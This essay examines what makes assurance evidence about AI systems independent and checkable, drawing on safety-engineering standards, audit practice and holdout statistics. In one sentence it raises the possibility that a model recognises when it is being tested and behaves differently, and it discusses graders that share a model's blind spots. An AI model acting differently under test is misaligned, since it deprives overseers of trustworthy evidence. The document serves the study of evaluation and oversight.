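# Independence requirements for assurance evidence about AI systems

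## What makes evidence about an AI system checkable by an outsider

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. Regulators have long wanted it before an aircraft carries passengers or a nuclear plant runs, and investors want something similar from accountants before they trust a company's figures. With artificial intelligence (AI), customers, insurers, officials and members of the public want it, and they have to judge a developer's statements about a model they did not build and usually cannot inspect. Assurance evidence is the records, test results, proofs and observations they can examine to judge for themselves. Many disputes about this evidence concern independence, which can mean that the tester does not work for the developer, that the test questions are new to the model, or that a second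 check does not repeat the mistakes of the first. A related demand is that nobody should have to take the developer's word.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, starts from the fact that nobody can simply know that a system is right. The nearest substitute is confidence, a psychological state that is rational only when reasons support it, and assurance supplies those reasons. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, describes assurance of safety-critical systems generally in almost the same words, as providing grounds for justified confidence in properties such as safety and security.

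For an outsider to check evidence, it must bear on a claim that could turn out false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can make it more or less likely. The paper argues that developers' claims are often too vague to meet this standard. A critic can find very little to refute in a promise to act in society's interest, but could test the claim that "the model helps with at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests" once the developer has defined "dangerous" and "helps".

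Evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why observations made under particular conditions support a claim about the system in ordinary use, and people skip it most easily. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak point for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with tools and memory. A test campaign can satisfy every procedural requirement even if nobody has examined whether the system's behaviour in tests supports conclusions about its behaviour in ordinary use.

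Engineers divide checking into verification, which determines whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which determines whether the specification serves the system's real purpose. Suppose a developer's specification lists twelve kinds of dangerous request and the model refuses all twelve. The model passes verification, but if the list leaves out an important thirteenth kind, validation has failed, and further tests on the twelve won't reveal the omission. The distinction is somewhat less clear in machine learning. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, the specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples, which is always incomplete, and formal methods do not yet scale to large networks. Engineers therefore rely on testing. Writers on auditing use "verification" more loosely. *Frontier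 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the confirmation of any specific claim, such as how much computing power was used in training.

An assessment involves at least three parties: the developer, the people who rely on the developer's claim, and the assessor who checks it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the users and the practitioner. It also requires its members to settle the criteria for judging the subject matter, gather sufficient and appropriate evidence, and write a report. In the strict sense, an assessor is a third party if they neither built the system nor are buying or using it, and have no stake in the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the assessor be external to the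 team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include a consultant who has a stake in the result because they hope the developer will hire them again.

### Developer confidence and assurance evidence

A developer can have good reasons for trusting a model that are of no use to anyone else. An engineer who has spent a year on a model's safety training knows which shortcuts the team refused to take, which colleague can be relied on to read the data, and which alarming result was a logging error. Little of this is written down. The team also shares assumptions about what users will ask and what counts as harm. These may be sound too, but nobody records them because nobody on the team disputes them.

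Assurance evidence must convince a competent sceptic who was not there when it was produced, does not know the people who produced it and may well dispute their assumptions. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies can draw on inside access, but their conflicts of interest make their statements less credible, while outsiders may be more credible but lack that access.

A developer can build a system well and still produce weaker evidence that it works than an independent tester would. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a coding model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, build three small software services from written specifications and write its own tests for them. The model built each service five times, and all fifteen programs passed a set of tests it had never seen. Sion and April then planted 46 faults, one at a time, in reference versions of the services to measure how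 many the builder's tests would catch. Those tests caught 85.1% on average. Tests written by a second instance of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%.

One specification required the key that prevents duplicate payments to belong to the user rather than to a login session. The builder got this right in every run but never tested it. Against two planted faults of this type, the builder's tests scored 0 out of 10 and the second instance's tests scored 6 out of 10. The program was therefore correct on this point, but the builder's test report would have given an outsider no evidence of that. The services were small, and on one of the three the builder's tests did as well as the others, so the size of the effect should not be taken as typical, but its existence is enough to show that a program can be correct without being checkable from its builder's tests.

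A correct system can also fail a test. Rushby notes that the mechanism that decides whether a system passes, which engineers call the oracle and AI researchers usually call the grader, may be wrong. In Sion and April's study, a bug in the test-running software made many valid tests fail on every program. A release rule that blocked any program with a failed test would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs in the condition with the most thorough independent testing. It would have stopped 8 with the bug fixed, and 2 with invalid tests set aside.

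A badly built system can also pass a sound test, because the test measures behaviour, not workmanship. A careless team with no records may produce a model that meets its claim. Rushby stresses that a faulty system is not certain to fail, because something has to trigger the fault first. Suppose a model has a defect that one dangerous request in 10,000 will trigger. It has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 such requests, chosen at random, without a failure. If the claim was that at most 1 in 1,000 would cause a failure, the claim is true and the pass is fair, even if the code is poor.

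The developer's own testing still has value, but outsiders need some way to check it. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, reports commenters' view that internal assessments feed into independent ones, and suggests that outside evaluators could make checking those internal assessments one of their main tasks.

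### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer says that its model helps with at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. As evidence, the developer reports that it tested the model on 3,000 dangerous requests and the model helped with none of them.

Write p for the true rate at which the model helps. The chance that it gets through one request safely is 1 − p, and if the requests are independent draws, the chance that it gets through all 3,000 is (1 − p)^3000. For a model with p = 1% that chance is less than one in a trillion. With p = 0.2% it is about 1 in 400, and with p = 0.1% about 1 in 20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had exactly a 5% chance:

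(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%

Taking logarithms turns the equation into 3000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 2.996/3000. For any reasonably large number of tests n with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

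Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the exact minimum for a bound of 1 in 1,000 as 2,995 clean trials. The developer ran five more than that. Srivastava cautions that a clean run puts an upper bound on the rate but does not establish that the rate is 0.1% or zero. Srivastava also says the developer should fix the tolerable rate before testing, since otherwise it can choose a threshold that the result already meets. The 95% means that a model whose real rate exceeds the bound would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true.

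A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the results would no longer support the claim at this level of confidence. Supporting it again would take roughly 4,740 tests in total, with no second failure.

How many tests a person wants also depends on what they already believe, and here the developer's private confidence can enter the sum. Rushby writes the probability that a system fails on a random demand as a product:

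P(fails) = P(fails, if faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free))

On Rushby's account, early nuclear regulators seem to have given zero probability to the system being fault-free, and asked for enough testing to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had been 90% confident that the system had no faults, testing to 1 in 100 would have given the same overall figure. That would have reduced the number of failure-free trials needed from 2,995 to 299, though Rushby admits to simplifying the statistics. A developer who is sure of the work may therefore sincerely think 300 tests are enough, while a sceptic who assumes the system is faulty needs ten times as many. The smaller number is hard to justify for a large AI model anyway. The National Academies found that learned components have significant error rates because of their statistical nature, and few people would be 90% confident that a model would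 never help with any dangerous request.

### What the bound takes for granted

A sceptic will challenge the premises of test evidence rather than the arithmetic. Richard and colleagues note that test evidence comes from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures, and that each of these has to match the world for the evidence to apply outside the test. Rushby suggests weighing evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the tests are run properly, 3,000 clean results are far more likely from a very safe model than from a model that helps 1% of the time. But if a flaw in the test would have produced clean results from either model, they have no weight, however many tests there were.

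The requests must resemble real ones, and testers must draw each one separately. If the 3,000 requests are ten rewordings each of 300 requests, and the model treats all rewordings alike, there were only 300 tests and the bound is 1%. Resemblance is harder to establish than separateness because people with bad intentions don't send a random sample of requests. They keep trying until something works. Srivastava limits results on misuse to the effort and version tested, because attackers respond to the system and its controls.

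The developer must not have used the test requests during development. A model trained on them may refuse them because it has memorized them, but still help with a close variant. Reusing the same test data also weakens the evidence in subtler ways, which data scientists have studied at length.

Another AI model may well have graded the 3,000 answers. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers and misses the rest at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%. This is tolerable because an assessor can measure the miss rate and correct for it. A grader that misses exactly the answers the model gets wrong is much worse. If both mistake a coded harmful request for an innocent chemistry question, the model helps, the grader approves, and the clean score puts no limit on how often this happens.

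The tester must have had nothing to gain from the result. A single failure is enough to defeat the claim, so a tester who wants the system to pass can save the claim by generously reclassifying that failure as a misunderstanding. Selective reporting can have the same effect. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a developer that ran twenty batches of 3,000 trials would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may also soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

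The tested model must be the deployed one. Rushby treats test evidence as void if the software tested was not exactly the software in question. For an AI product, the instructions, tools and filters must match too, because they also change what a user can get from it. Srivastava proposes tying every item of evidence to a recorded configuration and, by default, invalidating any evidence that depends critically on the model after a major model change.

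Last, the model must behave the same way in tests as it does in use, which is uncertain for systems that may be able to recognise when they are being tested.

### Kinds of independence

Different professions have concentrated on different premises, and each has tended to treat its own as the heart of the matter.

| Property of the evidence | What it requires | Premise it protects in the example | Who stresses it most |
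|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of people | The assessor did not build the system and gains nothing from a particular verdict | The tester had nothing to gain | Safety engineers and auditors |
| Independence of data | The test data played no part in developing the system | The requests were new to the model | Data scientists |
| Independence of errors | One check missing a fault does not make it more likely that another misses it too | The grader does not share the model's mistakes | Software reliability researchers |
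| Checkable evidence | Anyone can confirm that the evidence is correct without trusting whoever produced it | The tested model is the deployed one | Cryptographers and specialists in formal proof |

Evidence can have some of these properties without the others. An outside assessor who reuses the developer's old test questions has independence of people but not of data. If the developer's own staff test on requests collected last week, the data is independent but the people are not. The National Academies recommend a separate checking team that gathers its own data, which would provide both kinds of independence.

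Assessors' independence also comes in degrees. Srivastava distinguishes four, from least to most independent: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same managers, an internal unit with its own reporting line, and an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. More independence does not make the evidence correct, as Srivastava notes, because a disinterested assessor can still use a bad grader.

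Independence of errors is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Suppose one check misses 10% of harmful answers and a second misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 2% of harmful answers. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, both will miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. An outsider cannot tell from an organisation chart which case holds. Sion and April describe this problem in software, where code and tests based on the same misreading of a specification agree with each other even though both are wrong.

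Checkable evidence requires less trust in whoever produced it. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, regardless of who found the factors. *AgentStripes* (2026), a proposed grading scheme for AI agents, applies this idea to tests: when anyone can re-run a developer's evidence, its integrity depends on the re-run rather than on the developer.

Even if evidence has every property in the table, the test requests may not resemble real ones, and the model may behave differently when tested. The properties can also conflict. If the developer published its 3,000 requests with the model's answers, an outsider could redo the grading but still could not tell which model had produced the answers. Publication would also make the requests unreliable for testing the next model, which could be trained on them.

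## The safety-engineering view: assessors separate from the builders

Engineers who build aircraft controls, chemical plants and railway signals usually call evidence independent if someone who did not design the system has assessed it. This assessor examines the case for the system's safety before it goes into service, and must be more independent of the design team when a failure could do more harm. The practice developed around software that people write line by line, and it suits trained AI models less well.

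### The argument from incentives

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, bases the argument for this separation on incentives. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who has to decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who will collect a large bonus if approval comes on time and has promised to fire an assessor who withholds it and ruin their name in the industry. The assessor also has family or health troubles that make losing the job unthinkable. Koopman concedes that this is a long list of pressures, but thinks a small fraction of them would probably be enough to corrupt a real assessment.

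The risk of being found out may not stop the head of engineering from launching a dangerous car. Koopman argues that everyone further up is under similar pressure to launch, including the chief executive, whom the board will dismiss if a late launch costs the company its next round of funding. The reward for launching arrives on a known date, while an accident may never happen, or may happen only after the company has paid the bonuses and the owners have sold their shares. The temptation is greatest with a car that is fairly safe but not safe enough, because a plainly dangerous one would probably crash early. Even if everyone inside the company is honest, they all gain from meeting the deadline, so only someone whose interests lie elsewhere can be relied on to say that the company must miss it.

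Koopman therefore calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular verdict, apart from their duty to use sound professional judgement. The competence requirement is easy to overlook, but without it a company that only wants approval can choose honest reviewers who lack the relevant expertise. For example, a board of experts in vehicle operations who know little about machine learning may be unable to find the flaw in the engineers' account. Incentives can also be indirect. Koopman mentions an assessor who is under no pressure to approve a system but holds a few million dollars in stock options that will be worthless if the launch is late.

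The argument does not show that the assessor must come from another company. An employee with a secure job and no shares could meet Koopman's definition, while an outside consultant who hopes for another contract could fail it.

### Separation in proportion to harm

An incentive is hard to write into a standard, so most standards specify organisational distance instead. The most influential is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and whose current edition dates from 2010. It covers functional safety, roughly the safety that comes from electronic systems that detect a hazard and act on it. Each such function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, according to how much the plant's safety depends on it. The SIL then determines who may assess it, in a scheme that Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces from the standard:

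| Safety integrity level | Minimum separation of the assessor | Preferred separation in harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | – |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | – |

Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scheme for American mines and listed factors that should lead a project to choose the greater separation, including complexity, a novel design or technology, no standard design, and no experience with similar systems or service history. A newly trained AI model would meet nearly all of these conditions.

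The categories are less strict than their names suggest. According to IEC guidance quoted by Omron, a maker of automation equipment, an "independent organisation" can belong to the same company as the people responsible for the development if its management and resources are separate from theirs. A small firm, however, may have to hire an outsider to find an independent person. Sammarco and Fries count a division or subsidiary of the developer as a "third party", though its stake in the result means it isn't one in the strict sense. Yokogawa makes safety equipment and offers independent assessments of systems of any make, presumably including its own. The table might allow that if the assessing unit is separate enough, but under Koopman's definition one would first want to know what the unit would lose by failing a Yokogawa system.

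ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels of independence for checks on safety work. At I0, the standard recommends that someone other than the person who produced the work check it, and at I1 it requires this. At I2 the checker comes from outside the team, and at I3 from outside the department. Koopman regards these levels as a start, but objects that they assume companies run like traditional carmakers and ignore problems in senior management. A reviewer from another department may still report to a chief executive who has a deadline to meet.

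In aviation, independence requirements apply to individual tasks. DO-178C, the standard against which authorities judge airborne software, consists largely of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. Some of these must be satisfied "with independence", and the number grows with the severity of the consequences of a failure. For verification, this means that someone other than the item's developer, or a suitable tool, does the checking, so a close colleague of the developer may qualify. For quality assurance, independence also means that staff have the authority to ensure corrections happen.

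### Who manages the reviewers, and who funds them

IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation, whose current edition dates from 2024, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. NASA uses the same division in its own software assurance standard, which NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* quotes at length. ("IV&V" is independent verification and validation.)

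Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s study of the Space Shuttle's software, extends this to tools. If reviewers have to share a compiler or a simulator with the developers, they should run their own extra tests on it, in case it hides errors from both groups. An assessor who scores an AI model with the developer's grader faces the same risk.

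Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers, and decide for themselves which parts to examine, how and when. NASA adds that they must be able to report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. The reviewers need not hold the money themselves, but nobody should be able to stop an unwelcome inquiry by withdrawing its funding.

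A team can have one kind of independence without another. During the Shuttle programme, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the programme because it reported to the centre's director, but the Shuttle programme office paid for part of this work. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, also checked the flight software. They were separate companies from the developers but reported to NASA at the same level. The Shuttle committee of the National Academies called this a modified form of independence. Its example of the full or "classical" form was the Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. The least independent reviewers were "embedded" ones, who sit with the developers, use the same checklists and report to the same managers. They rely only on their own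 diligence and may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision.

Today NASA's own IV&V facility does this work for most missions. The work starts while the mission is still a concept and continues through requirements, design, code and testing. The review team is orders of magnitude smaller than the development team and cannot read everything, so it first ranks the software's functions by how likely they are to contain faults and how much harm those faults would do. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has the reviewers check whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond properly under adverse conditions. They log each problem and track it until it is closed. The most serious problems go through an additional internal review before the project receives them.

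NASA sometimes lets a contractor choose and hire the reviewer of its own work. In these cases NASA may send a surveillance team to attend the meetings, read the reviewer's plan and confirm that findings reach the people who must accept the risk. The team does not normally repeat the technical analysis. It exists because NASA does not assume that a reviewer hired by the contractor is independent.

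Separating reviewers from developers has disadvantages. Representatives of the US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further a review team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. A distant reviewer may not see a fault that a close reviewer would catch at the design stage until programmers have built on it. The committee also saw an advantage in using reviewers from inside the company, because they already know the system.

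Most of the evidence that separate reviewers find faults others miss is testimony. The same Air Force representatives said that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that developers had reason to be more careful when a capable team was present. NASA reports that problems were discovered well into the operation of both the Shuttle and the International Space Station, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them, and that new methods and perspectives reveal more. These accounts are plausible and come from people with long experience. But they include no count of faults and no comparison with the same number of extra reviewers from the developers' own team, who would surely have found something too. NASA's account also reflects the experience of the programme that provides the reviews. And since the Shuttle had outside reviewers by the early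 1990s, independent review may also have missed some of the faults that were discovered late.

Sion and April's experiment comes closer to a measurement. Tests written by a fresh instance of a coding model caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests. Neither instance had pay or a job at stake, so the result supports the value of technical independence, meaning a fresh view, but doesn't show whether managerial or financial independence helps.

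### Conflicts of interest under UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, is closer to Koopman's definition than the older standards are. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the product is acceptably safe. According to Koopman, the standard requires assessors to disclose any potential conflict of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must not have worked on the engineering, and their line of management must be sufficiently independent of the design team's. A consultancy can therefore help a company prepare for its assessment or carry it out, but the same team cannot do both.

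For life-critical systems, the standard also requires an external body to confirm that the assessor is independent, and that body must itself be accredited to judge assessors. This means that neither the developer nor the assessor decides whether the assessor is independent, but the public has to trust one more organisation.

At least in its first edition, ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but not an external one, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard. UL lists the treatment of external and independent assessment among the parts revised in the second edition, published in March 2022. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, from ULSE, which issues the standard, describes conformity as resting on both self-assessment and independent assessment. According to the 2021 guide, self-assessment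 has experts from the development team examine the technical substance, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its support.

The guide also says that the developer need not show the safety case to the public or to any third party, and that the assessor's report gives the degree of conformity without disclosing the safety case's contents. A passenger who reads that a robotaxi conforms to UL 4600 therefore has a verdict, and may have good reason to trust whoever reached it, but has no assurance evidence to examine.

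### One safety function from specification to start-up

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a chemical reactor that has to shut down automatically, or "trip", if its pressure rises too high. Suppose this shutdown function has been placed at SIL 3.

The builders, here the plant's owner and its contractors, write the evidence. It includes the hazard analysis, the reasons for choosing SIL 3, and a safety requirements specification containing the sentence "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure". A more detailed document gives the signal's path from the pressure sensor through an input module and the safety controller to a valve. Another identifies the sensor as PT-101 and the valve as XV-101, and lists the rack, card and channel to which each is wired. An assessor can use these documents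 to trace the original requirement to a particular wire.

Manufacturers reuse some of the evidence, because documenting every method again for each delivery would be expensive. They write a safety manual and have an outside firm certify it. ABB's safety controller, for instance, has a certificate from the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The reactor's assessor can rely on that certificate and concentrate on how the plant uses the controller.

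IEC 61511, the standard's version for process plants, sets out five stages at which an independent assessment can take place. Only the third is compulsory before start-up. For SIL 3, the assessor must come from a different department at minimum, and often comes from another company. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on interviews and documents. They sample the main documents instead of reading them all. Lundteigen's checklist includes whether the valve stays in its safe position until someone resets the system, whether duplicated sensors run through separate cards so that one fault cannot disable both, and whether anyone has calculated how fast the trip must act.

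For mining machines, Sammarco and Fries expect more of the assessor, who traces each safeguard through the whole development process and selects which tests to witness. If the builders chose the tests, the assessor would see those the builders expected to pass.

The assessor records the findings in a report. In the mining guidance, this report lists every document the assessor examined, with its version number, and separates the SILs that have adequate justification from those that lack it. It also lists the safety claims without enough support, the corrective actions needed, and the assessors and their affiliations. The verdict is acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Later readers can use the version numbers to check whether the report covers the software now running, and the affiliations to judge how far to trust the verdict.

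The power to block start-up is divided. The supplier must resolve the open items, but under the process-industry rules the plant's owner keeps final responsibility for safety, as Yokogawa tells its customers. The owner may not start the plant without the third-stage assessment, and authorities can halt operations if a company fails to provide evidence of safety. The assessor gives a verdict but does not necessarily have a veto. Similarly, NASA's reviewers recommend whether a project should proceed, and its managers decide.

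Koopman thinks many arrangements fail at this point. An adverse opinion may never be written down, or may become a guideline that senior managers regularly ignore. Koopman proposes that a company's stakeholders require a positive independent assessment before any release, which turns the pressure to meet a date into pressure to pass the assessment. This helps only if the assessor can withstand that pressure, so the remedy depends on the independence it is meant to reinforce.

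### When the software is learned from data

The reactor's assessor mostly examined evidence about how people had built the system. Standards rely on such evidence because tests alone cannot show reliability at the required levels. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, gives the failure limits, which depend on a function's SIL. For a function that acts on demand, the limits range from one failure in 10 demands to one in 100,000. For a function that works continuously, they range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the strictest on-demand limit takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The strictest limit for continuous operation takes about 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure, which is some 340,000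 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 identical systems running side by side.

So the standards add requirements on method, and tighten them as the SIL rises. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, documentation of every development step is mandatory at all four levels, but must be more thorough at the higher ones. The standard strongly advises programmers to avoid features that make code hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers. At SIL 3 and 4 it also strongly advises automated checks of the error-prone parts of the language. A mistake in the pressure limit would then have to go unnoticed in a written requirement, a design and readable code by several people who compared each with the one before, although this doesn't prove that the reactor will trip.

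A learned component breaks this chain, because nobody writes the step from requirement to behaviour. In a 2025 study, the National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. The program that trained it could have been free of errors, with every version recorded and every approval signed. An assessor who checked all of that would have learned that the engineers worked carefully, but not that the system relied on snow to identify bears.

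According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. It requires a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, reviewers cannot read the trained system as they would ordinary code, and it may behave unexpectedly if the data was incomplete. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes some ways to address these problems, and work is under way to turn it into a formal standard.

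The National Academies also conclude that today's learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training lowers the average error rate, but it can do so by increasing errors on rare cases, which may be the dangerous ones. The National Academies propose that engineers specify a component by the amount of training data and the kinds of variation the data must contain, then demonstrate the component's accuracy separately in each situation. Even so, some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment. For example, a detector meant to raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects can be tested only on unfamiliar objects that somebody thought of, and no one can confirm in advance that these resemble the ones it will encounter.

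Process evidence can still show, for instance, that the engineers checked the labels on the training data or that the model in the product is the version they tested. But it supports a much weaker inference about the AI's behaviour than it does about the reactor trip's. The IET therefore suggests that engineers first apply the existing standards to every part of the system that is still conventional software. For the rest, it says, they should find principles equivalent to the standards' own and justify the equivalence. If they can't, they should confine the AI to functions that do not affect safety, perhaps with a conventional safeguard that keeps it within limits.

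Frequent changes also make AI systems harder to assess. AI developers expect to improve a model continually as new data comes in, but conventional practice requires engineers to verify and validate a safety system again in full after each change. Sammarco and Fries strongly recommended yearly follow-up assessments for their two higher levels. On that schedule, the assessment of a model that changes every month would be out of date for most of the year.

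The National Academies study still sees a need for separate assessors, even though much of what they used to read now provides little information. In its approach, a separate checking team decides what data it needs for each learned component and gathers that data itself. The study also recommends that several teams write requirements independently, because close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid, though a weaker one if the teams share the same blind spots. It also advises that separate teams specify and collect the test data for the component that decides whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for.

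Koopman's argument applies at least as strongly to a learned component, since the head of engineering's bonus does not depend on how the software was made. Separation also has a purpose unrelated to bonuses. As the National Academies observe, developers who find an example their model has never met will usually want to train on it. Once they do, the example can no longer show how the model copes with novelty, so a conscientious team will use up such examples unless someone outside the team holds others back.

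## The data-science view: test data separate from development

Data scientists test a model on examples held back from its development. They ask whether anything about those examples could have influenced the model. If nothing did, and the examples are a fair sample of the cases that matter, the test gives an error rate with a known margin of error, and the calculation doesn't depend on who employs the tester.

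### Training, validation and held-out test sets

Developers usually divide their examples at random into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, then use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to decide such things as how long to train. They keep the test set, also called the held-out set or holdout, aside until the model is finished, and use it only to measure the result. The term "validation" causes confusion. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that in machine learning it means the development team's own frequent checks during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment. Because developers use the validation set to tune the model, a good validation score may reflect little more than that tuning.

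Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reduces the practice to a simple trick: split the data, rank models on the test set, and let "anything" go on the training set. Developers can have this freedom because the guarantee does not depend on how they made the model. Suppose a finished model has a true error rate e in some population of cases. A tester draws n cases from that population independently and measures an error rate ê. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

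P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, the right-hand side falls to 5% when ε is about 0.043, so the measured rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the model's design, the builders' diligence or the tester's salary, provided that the team reports the score honestly and nothing about the examples reached the model beforehand. That makes the formula attractive for learned components, whose workings an assessor cannot read.

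Developers can easily break the second condition by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note that the estimate is valid because the model is independent of the holdout, but that in practice developers rarely use a holdout only once.

### How reuse breaks the guarantee

If 1,000 "classifiers" label examples yes or no by flipping a coin, and each is scored on 1,000 examples, half of them truly yes, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. Their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Any one classifier has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 55% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 58%. The best score will therefore be around 55%. A developer who publishes only that score is reporting a real measurement of a classifier that does no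 better than chance.

A sceptic can allow for this if the developer discloses how many models it tried and had fixed them all beforehand. The chance of a misleading score is at most k times larger for k models than for one, and solving for the margin gives

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

For 1,000 models and 1,000 examples, the margin is 7.3 points, which is more than enough to cover the lucky 55%. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of k, a million models would widen it only to 9.4 points.

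The allowance fails once developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a developer keeps the coin-flippers that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, by about 1.3 points on average, and the vote adds these small advantages together. With 1,000 coin-flippers, the combined model scores about 72% on the same examples but 50% on new ones.

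| Coin-flippers scored on 1,000 examples | Margin if the developer fixed every model beforehand | Score of a vote among those above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 52% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 72% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 96% |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the general rule. For k models chosen independently of n test examples, the error is of order √(log k / n). A simple adaptive strategy, in which later choices depend on earlier scores, can raise the error to √(k/n). The developer in the example never saw a test question or a correct answer, but the scores alone provided enough information to build a model that fitted the test set.

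Textbooks recommend a fresh sample after every choice that depended on the old one. This is safe but needs a lot of data, since a developer who makes m such choices has to divide the data m ways. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) worked out how far one could reduce the data needed. To answer m questions within a tolerance τ, a tester needs a sample of order log m / τ² if the analyst fixes the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the tester returns exact averages, the sample has to grow in proportion to m. Adding a little random noise to every answer cuts this to roughly √m.

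### The reusable holdout

The 2015 paper turned that idea into a procedure called Thresholdout. An analyst has the training set but can consult the holdout only through a program. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain model is, and the program computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a small threshold, which has noise added to it, the program returns the training-set answer, and the analyst learns only that the holdout answer is close to it. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

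The protection comes from differential privacy, which means that a procedure's output hardly changes when any single record changes. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual holdout examples cannot fit a model to their quirks, but can still learn about the population. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), analysts don't need to understand differential privacy to use the method.

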